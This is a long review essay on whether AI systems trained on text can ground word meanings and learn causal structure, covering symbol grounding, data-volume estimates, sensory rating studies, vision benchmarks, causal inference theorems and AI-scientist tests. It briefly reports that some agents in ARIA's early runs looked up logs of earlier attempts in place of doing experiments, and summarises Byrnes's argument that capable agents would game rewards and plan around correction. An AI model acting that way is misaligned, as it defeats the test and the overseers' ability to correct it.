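Some philosophers and linguists think text has a more basic limit than missing detail, because it doesn't connect words to the things they refer to. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would have nowhere to start.

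Harnad proposed connecting some symbols directly to sensory experience and building the others out of them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse", and will recognise the first one she sees. On this view, a system that has only read has no words grounded in experience to build on, but a fairly small set of them could support a very large vocabulary learned by description. Even a modest sensor might therefore be very useful to a system that has read widely.

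### The octopus on the cable

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, no matter how much training data it gets.

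In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends something B used to say in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks. She asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the same question, and it produced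 "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also give a narrower example, in which a model trains on all the Java code published on GitHub but never sees a program run. Someone then asks it for a program's output. Bender and Koller admit that this looks unfair, and say that is their point, because the training data doesn't include what programs do.

Bender and Koller also discuss a good objection, which is that published code contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. They accept that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests, but they count this as partial grounding, because somebody has to equip the learner to recognise a test as a test. This concession weakens their argument considerably, because ordinary text is also full of statements that link words to results, such as a recipe followed by complaints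 that the cake collapsed.

Current chat assistants give sensible advice about bears and can work out what short programs will return. Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus with no access to meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep finding new things to say. Since assistants cope with new questions, they must have learned more than a list of replies. They aren't a clean test of the argument, though, because most have also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

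### Whether relations between words are enough

Xie and Alanwar review several replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that text can teach many of these relations. Anders Søgaard goes further, arguing that a model can probably learn even what words refer to, because the patterns of similarity among words resemble those among the things they name.

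Someone with a list of distances between unnamed towns and a map without labels could match the towns to the map if the distances were accurate enough, because only one arrangement would fit. In the same way, text shows that "lemon" is close to "lime", further from "banana" and a long way from "coal". If pictures of these things form the same pattern, a system could match words to pictures without anyone labelling the pictures.

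Some translation programs already match two languages in roughly this way, after training on separate texts in each. Bender and Koller concede that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This inference makes their argument very hard to refute, but it also means the argument can no longer be used to predict what a system trained on text can't do.

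A mathematical result by William Merrill and colleagues falls between the two camps. They studied learners that see only statements that two expressions are equal, much like unit tests. If every expression always has the same value, the learner can reproduce the meanings. If values depend on context, there may be no program that can do this in every case. Everyday language depends heavily on context ("it's cold in here"), but a learner could still succeed in most of the cases people care about.

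An older point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam also counts against the octopus argument. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they use the word "elm" correctly because their community includes experts who can. Failing to pick out a coconut therefore doesn't prove that a speaker means nothing by "coconut". The comparison with the octopus is imperfect, though, because people who confuse elms with beeches have at least seen trees.

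### Do text models and image models agree?

Søgaard's reply requires that words and pictures form similar patterns. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by giving about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. For each item they listed the ten others that each model treated as most similar, then counted how many appeared on both lists.

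The overlap grew as the language models improved, reaching about 16%, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Models trained only on text and models trained only on pictures therefore represent the world in partly similar ways, and Xie and Alanwar cite this trend as evidence of convergence. But most of the neighbours still differ, so the overlap is a poor basis for matching individual words to pictures. Some of the mismatch may come from the captions, which mention only part of what a picture shows.

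Qiu (2025) reports a related result, that concepts organised much as people organise them can emerge in a model from predicting language alone.

A language model trained mainly on text compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, while PNG, a standard image format, compressed them to 58.5%. The model compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for a standard audio format. It is evidently good at finding patterns in unfamiliar data, but it could do this without connecting the word "dog" to any picture of a dog.

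### Sixteen thousand hours of seeing

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who helped develop neural networks for recognising images, argues from quantity that text alone will never produce human-level AI. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the total is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

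Xie and Alanwar cite a version of his calculation in which a child's eyes take in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. That puts the text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person over 50,000 years to read without a break at 12 bytes a second. With the smaller estimate for the eyes, the child takes in six times as much data as the model.

The smaller version of LeCun's figure is probably the better estimate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the capacity of each optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less, which is at most 25 megabytes a second for two eyes. The larger version of LeCun's figure is close to that maximum. Recordings from guinea pig eyes, scaled up to the human eye, give only about a tenth of that maximum, or 2.5 megabytes a second.

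The number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn, because much of the data is redundant. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns very little. Finzi and colleagues found the same mismatch when they compared data sets: images held the most information, but text held the most learnable structure. LeCun has answered that learners need redundancy, because data must be partly predictable to have any structure to discover. This is true, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much structure there is.

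### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate how much information people's actions contain. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Typing slows down sharply if the text is random letters.

Other skills give similar rates. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits a second, and estimates for reading range from 28 to 45. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in under 4 gigabytes in 100 years.

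On this measure the four-year-old has taken in only about 72 megabytes. The training text, measured the same way at 1 bit per character, comes to about 2.5 terabytes, or some 35,000 times as much, which reverses LeCun's comparison.

But the 10 bits measure something narrower than learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. It excludes the typist's posture and the force of each keystroke. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information people handle.

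Zheng and Meister consider whether the brain absorbs much more without our noticing. They cite experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed how their visual cortex developed. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation works for a simple statistic that is the same across the visual field, but it is much less convincing for what a child learns about faces or about how milk spills from a tipped cup.

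A child also inherits information through its genes, which complicates the comparison further. Zheng and Meister put an upper limit of about 0.8 gigabytes on what the genome could contribute to the brain, and nobody knows how much of that describes the physical world.

### Children who never receive the visual bytes

Children born blind are a better test of LeCun's argument than any of these estimates, because they receive none of the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. According to rough estimates from the 1980s, touch carries a million bits a second, hearing and smell a hundred thousand each, and taste a thousand. Together, these senses would deliver about 9 × 10¹² bytes over 16,000 hours.

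| Learner | What is counted | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted four-year-old | Signals from the eyes | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Language model | Text, as stored | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Four-year-old born blind | Signals from the other senses | 9 × 10¹² |
| Language model | Text, at 1 bit per character | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Any four-year-old | 10 bits for every waking second | 7 × 10⁷ |

A blind child receives less than a tenth as much sensory data as a sighted child, and less than half as much data as a language model receives in text, yet grows up able to speak and reason. Intelligence therefore doesn't depend simply on the amount of data. LeCun's conclusion could still be right for another reason, because a blind child can touch things, move around and drop a spoon, none of which is possible through text.

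Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied what people born blind know about how things look. In one study, blind and sighted adults ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two groups broadly agreed on everything but colour.

If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others tell them, they should have known colour best, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The pattern of disagreements instead suggested that blind people mostly inferred an animal's looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur. Colour is harder to infer, since nothing else about an elephant implies that it is grey.

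In another study by the group, blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas probably have the same colour and that two cars may well differ. They also gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about invented objects. The blind participants knew fewer colour facts but understood equally well why things have the colours they do.

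Language therefore seems to convey how things work better than it conveys arbitrary facts. This may not apply to language models, which have read "grey elephant" far more often than any person hears it. These studies also do not show that a mind can do without any senses, because the participants could touch and hear, and knew from experience what fur feels like.

### Rating the smell of a flower

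In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the gaps in models directly, using existing surveys in which thousands of people had rated words. Some questions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct link to a sense. Others asked how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, people might rate "flower" for smell and for use of the torso.

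In 2023, the researchers asked four models the same questions, using about 4,400 words for the senses and actions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. Because the models kept replying that they had no body, the researchers asked them how *human beings* experience each thing.

They then checked whether a model's ratings were as close to one person's as another person's would be. With four models and 18 features there were 72 comparisons:

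| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Actions | 20 | 2 |

The text-only models did not match people on any feature related to senses or actions. The text may lack this information because people seldom write about which muscles they use, although in principle they could. It may also be that such knowledge requires a body. Xu and colleagues mention both explanations but can't distinguish between them.

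Training on images appeared to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in the improvement. GPT-4's ratings of touch also got closer to people's, although it has no sense of touch, as one would expect if a little grounding extends to related concepts, as in Harnad's zebra example.

However, GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so training on images may not explain its better results. All six matches on senses and actions came from GPT-4, while Gemini, which also trained on images, had none. For Google's models, the link with sight accounted for only 26% of the variation. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performs about as well as GPT-4. Some of the apparent benefit of training on images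 may therefore have come from learning more from text.

### Current models and easy pictures

Leading assistants now take images and sound as well as text, so they no longer depend entirely on descriptions. They still get some questions about pictures wrong that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google tested 18 models on 544 short questions, 58% of which came with an image. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

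The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked four people to answer one question from each group without tools, and kept the group only if at least three got it right. To find weak spots, they also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test doesn't represent everyday use.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The people answered 91% of the questions they attempted correctly, so they also made mistakes on these "easy" questions. The models did worse when they had to get all four variants right four times each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 92% chance of doing so, and the top five averaged 86%.

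A language model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73% of them to visual mistakes, and a second model attributed 72%. The most common of these mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). On the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse.

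Extra reasoning made little difference to performance on vision tasks. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Across all 18 models, object counting improved by just 2 points. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in a test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

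### Whether the picture or the model is at fault

People found the answers in the images, so the information was there. Newer models also extract more of it from the same files. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% for consistency on the vision questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. Both came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so question selection can't explain the gap.

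It is harder to say where inside a system the detail gets lost, because Kelly and colleagues did not look inside the models. Their results fit two explanations. A typical model first passes an image through an encoder, a network that turns pixels into a form the language model can use. If the encoder discards the steam above one mug, the data processing inequality means that no amount of reasoning about its output can recover that detail. That would explain why extra reasoning helps so little. But the detail might also survive the encoder and then go unused.

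Other experiments show that models sometimes ignore information they receive. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would give more weight to whichever was more reliable. The models shifted in that direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text.

One robot control system followed its instructions in 97% of trials when nothing else indicated the task. It never followed a changed instruction in scenes where the layout had always been enough to identify the task during training. The system received the instruction each time, but it had not needed to use it in training.

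Encoders can also lose information in sound. Some audio models use encoders built for speech recognition and answer questions about a speaker's voice from the words alone. If the encoder counts as part of the sensor, this limits what the system can sense, but engineers can remove that limit by training a better encoder, without changing the microphone.

A chat assistant normally has no sensor for smell or touch. Better processing can't make up for that, so the assistant has to rely on what people have written. For both senses, the two text-only models that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

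## What a system learns by acting

A system that only reads, looks and listens can learn which things tend to occur together, but often not which one causes the other. To find out, someone usually has to change one thing deliberately and see what follows. If the system has to do this itself, a lack of actuators limits what it can know as well as what it can do.

### One log and two explanations

Suppose a system receives an hourly log from a factory, showing whether a pump and a fan are running. Each runs half the time, and they are in the same state 90% of the time:

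| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 45% | 5% |
| Pump off | 5% | 45% |

Perhaps the pump comes on at random and the fan copies it, with an error one hour in ten. Or perhaps the fan comes on at random and the pump copies it, with the same error rate. Both explanations produce exactly this table. But suppose an engineer switches the pump on by hand. If the fan copies the pump, the fan will run 90% of the time. If the pump copies the fan, the fan will still run 50% of the time.

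A longer log would not help, because each possible log is equally probable under both explanations. Someone trying to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity from a video of a falling apple would have the same problem. Forcing the pump on for ten hours could distinguish the two explanations. If the fan ran in all ten, the evidence would favour the first explanation by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

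A log with a reading every second might show that the pump always starts just before the fan. That would be good evidence that the pump triggers the fan, but a hidden timer that starts the pump and then the fan would produce the same log.

### The drug that seemed to help

The same problem can make a harmful action look like a good one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented example of a drug and compare two sets of survival rates:

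| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose who gets it | 74% | 32% |
| Everyone gets the same treatment | 25% | 40% |

In the example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all of these patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure, so most of those who take it are resistant. The drug helps resistant patients and kills all the others. An observer who knows only which patients took the drug and which survived would recommend it to everyone, and survival would fall to 25%.

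Bareinboim and colleagues use this example to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how many people who took the drug survived, and doing covers what would happen if everyone took it. Imagining covers what would have happened to particular people if things had gone differently. For instance, only about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. No experiment can measure this directly, because those patients can no longer be treated.

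Their causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level almost never settle all the questions at a higher level. "Almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a causal model with randomly chosen probabilities has zero chance of being one. Like the data processing inequality, the theorem sets a limit that more computing power cannot remove.

The theorem applies to a system that has only the data, however, and some knowledge of how the data arose can be enough to get round it. Suppose the observer also has the blood pressure readings, and knows that nothing else that affects survival influenced who got the drug. She can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Among the 23.75% with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived, against 70% of those who didn't. Among the rest, the figures were 1.6% and 30.7%. Weighting each group by its size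 gives

$$0.2375 \times 100\% + 0.7625 \times 1.6\% \approx 25\%$$

with the drug and 40% without it, which matches the results of treating everyone alike. The observer needed no experiment, but she did need to know how doctors made their choice. A doctor could tell her that in one sentence, so this kind of causal knowledge can arrive through a keyboard.

### Ten experiments for a thousand variables

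When nobody can supply such knowledge, the system needs experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. If each experiment sets only one variable at random, N − 1 experiments are enough. If an experiment can set any number of variables at random, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough and in the worst case necessary.

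A system can work out how eight variables influence one another in four experiments instead of seven. It numbers the variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. If the other variable responds, the randomised one influences it. If it doesn't, the influence either runs the other way or doesn't exist, and a fourth experiment, in which the system only observes, shows which. A thousand variables take 10 experiments instead of 999.

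These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, an unbiased sample, and that each experiment runs long enough to show exactly which variables are independent. A real factory would probably violate several of these assumptions. A system also needs an actuator for nearly every variable. With a thousand gauges to read and only one valve to turn, it can learn what the valve affects but may never learn how most of the other variables affect each other.

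### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An agent that knew only the log's statistics could still predict the fan from the pump very well as long as nobody touched the factory, but it would need more than those statistics to cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

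Their proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent can take an even-money bet that the fan is running. Before it decides, it learns that someone will force the pump on with probability q and otherwise force the fan off. If the fan copies the pump, the fan runs with probability 0.9q, so a perfect bettor accepts once q is above about 56%. If the pump copies the fan, the fan runs with probability 0.5q, and the bet is never profitable. Anyone who finds the value of q at which the agent starts accepting can therefore work out how strongly the pump affects the fan. The proof applies this idea to all the variables that affect the agent's score.

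The theorem applies only if the agent does well under changes to any of these variables and knows which change has occurred. A less complete model may be enough for an agent that does well under fewer changes. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the outcome by altering the environment, so it covers placing a bet but not pressing a switch. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do alter the environment.

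Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to learn how to adapt, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the direction of cause and effect, as in the factory log, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every such change.

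Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so that an agent could act intelligently without an internal one. Richens and colleagues show that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals with many steps must contain a predictive model, whether or not anyone designed it to. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some next state, then the agent's behaviour determines an estimate P̂ such that

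$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P = 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must contain an estimate of P accurate to within 0.075. For goals of 10,001 steps, the estimate must be accurate to within 0.0075.

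The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together and observe which one it pursues. For example, if a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which it is more likely to do successfully. The exception is agents whose goals concern only the next state. They need to know which action is best, but their choices don't establish how likely that action is to work.

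The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and that the environment has fixed laws and a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered an accurate model even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

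An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals than to adapt to a new environment. For example, an agent in a factory that knows what follows each of its actions can plan for any goal there, as long as the factory doesn't change. To adapt when someone rewires the factory, it also needs to know which machines drive which others.

### Two kittens on a carousel

The theorems describe what an agent must know, but not how it learns it. *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Richard Held and Alan Hein, 1963) reports a well-known experiment that seems to show that a learner must act for itself. Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. When the kittens were in the light, one of each pair could walk around inside a striped drum, while a beam carried the other around in a small gondola. Both therefore saw much the same thing, but only the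 walking kitten controlled what it saw.

Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a surface just below the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walkers always stepped off on the shallow side, while the passengers showed no clear preference. The passengers also did not stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface.

The experiment is weaker evidence about perception than people often assume, because all its tests required the kittens to move. The kittens that were carried may have seen the drop but not learned how to use their legs in response. They also behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so they quickly learned whatever they had lacked.

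Boredom is another possible explanation. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to avoid the drop if they had moving toy cars to watch. If so, paying attention can partly replace acting. The original experiment still supports the narrower claim that coordinating a body with its senses normally takes practice with that body.

### Learning to experiment by reading

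Language models learn from a much richer record than a kitten carried in a gondola does. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to do new experiments successfully just by reading about other people's.

In one experiment, a neural network was trained to imitate recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose connections were different each time. The expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, D strongly influenced E, and the network could choose its own interventions. It discovered the new connection and scored close to the maximum. The expert's strategy explained its choices much better than simple rules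 did, such as repeating whichever action had worked best so far. When the network could only watch during the test, it failed.

In another experiment, only five of ten variables mattered, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that never occurred in training. So it had learned how to find things out, not only what the expert had found.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. It first saw four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. It could then handle games in which the third feature determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

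Pearl argued that systems that learn only from data are stuck at the lowest level of his hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively received data can still include the results of interventions. Someone who only reads about an experiment can still learn from it what causes what. In the factory, the sentence "I switched the pump on by hand and the fan started" describes an intervention, and a language model can learn from it without touching the pump. Text contains many such reports, from medical trials to people's accounts of fixing their computers.

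This is a good reply to the claim that a system without actuators can't learn about causes. But the causal systems in these experiments were small and had no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that learning by acting is often more effective. Reading also gives a system only the results of experiments that somebody has done, so someone still has to act to find out what happens in cases nobody has tried.

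### Five worlds with unfamiliar laws

In June 2026 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, tested how well language models do when no one has published the answers. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a system built by Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha. ARIA placed Albert in five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five rules, and experiments there gave different results than they would on Earth.

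In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), each world had three to six simulated instruments for measuring things, changing them or both. The same language model filled separate roles in turn: exploring, proposing hypotheses and experiments, choosing which to test, operating the instruments and, if the logs grew too long, summarising them. The cycle continued until Albert submitted a theory or 24 hours had passed.

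ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. Two of the newest models at the time did as follows:

| World | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

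Overall scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, but the ecology, genetics and physics worlds each had rules that no model found. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't examine what the missed rules had in common.

In the chemistry world, both models had the same instruments and time limit, but one found five rules and the other found two, so the instruments can't explain the difference. The instruments probably don't explain the missed rules either, since ARIA describes all five worlds as completely observable. The models more likely failed to choose the right experiments or to see what the results meant.

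The scoring was generous because it kept the best of three runs, which rewards luck. Wrong rules weren't penalized, so a model could gain by guessing freely, though partly correct rules got no credit. Language models did the grading, and people checked many of the results. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA cut off their access. ARIA also did not report a version in which the models could only watch, so the results don't show how much they gained from intervening. The instruments were software, whereas real ones break and give noisy readings. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

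In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material, with a penalty for every experiment. ARIA ran the test 50 times for each model and set-up. Letting the model write its own programs, or keep notes on good strategies between runs, helped surprisingly little. A program sometimes improved the search, but in other runs the model spent most of its time debugging.

### The case for an "era of experience"

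Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They expect this data to eventually far exceed everything people have written. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people limits how capable an AI system can become. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each set of ideas by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system must do the same or it will only repeat existing knowledge.

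They think ratings from people similarly limit what a system can learn, because a system that learns from an expert's opinion of its plans can't discover plans that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from the plans' consequences instead. For example, an assistant that suggests cake recipes should learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, not from whether a cook thought the recipe looked good.

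Their best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is unusually good to learn from, because it gives results quickly and rejects invalid proofs. An AI health assistant whose advice takes months to show results learns much less from each attempt.

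Silver and Sutton also overstate how far human data confines a system to what people already know. Text contains observations whose consequences nobody has worked out, and the results of Lampinen and colleagues show that a system can learn from text how to make discoveries of its own. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, went beyond existing knowledge, and Claude had learned mathematics from human-written text. The counterexample is imperfect, though, because computer-checkable proofs offer the kind of feedback that Silver and Sutton recommend.

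In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that such agents will be very capable, but thinks they will learn to pursue the wrong things. If the reward depends on how many steps a user's fitness tracker records, an agent could increase its reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to correct such rewards over time. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it. His objection concerns what an agent would do with its knowledge, so it gives no reason to doubt that agents can gain that knowledge from experience.

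### When simulation can stand in for the world

A system can act in a simulation much faster and more cheaply than in the world, and with less risk. Silver and Sutton list many successes of this approach, including backgammon, Go, poker and several video games. They add that agents trained this way did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

A simulation of a board game leaves nothing out, because the simulated game is the game itself. Outside games, a simulation can replace experiments to the extent that its programmers already know the relevant mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues note that when the mechanisms are known, as in Newtonian physics, people can compute what an intervention would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A flight simulator needs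 accurate air flow over the wings, but it can leave out the smell of the cabin.

Programmers can also deal with unknown features of the world by varying them during training. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, while randomly changing features such as friction and the size of the cube. The network then worked on a real hand, although it failed on most of the hardest scrambles. The method works if reality falls within the range of the variations, but not if it differs in a way that nobody thought to vary.

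A simulator of the pump and the fan would have this problem. A programmer who has seen only the log must decide which machine copies the other before writing it. If she makes the pump copy the fan when the fan really copies the pump, an agent could experiment in her simulator indefinitely and still conclude that switching on the pump does nothing to the fan. Training a neural network on the log to serve as the simulator would not help, because the log fits both versions equally well. She could write a simulator for each version, but someone would have to switch on the real pump to find out which one describes the factory.

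## What actuators and waiting times allow a system to do

Actuators and waiting times limit what a system can do, and both limits can be calculated. A system that knows exactly what the factory pump does still can't switch it on without an actuator. Once the pump is running, thinking faster doesn't make the tank fill any sooner.

### Counting the outcomes within reach

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of how much an agent can do with a given set of sensors and actuators. They call it empowerment, and define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its later sensor readings:

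$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum covers every possible way of choosing the actions. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably switch a lamp on or off, and see the result, has 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of the command one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.531 bits, the same amount of information as the coin sensor with 10% errors provides.

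The main example is an agent on an endless grid of squares, with a sensor that reports its position. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. Because the result of every action is certain, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

| Steps | Action sequences | Squares within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
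|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

Most sequences are redundant, because going left and then right ends in the same place as staying put.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box can't move, an agent next to it can reach only 58 squares in five steps instead of 61. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can now end on the same square with the box in different places. Giving the agent five extra steps would add as much as the box does. If the sensor doesn't report where the box is, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits, even though the agent's pushes still move the box. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that the better sensor only lets the agent tell apart states of the world it could already produce.

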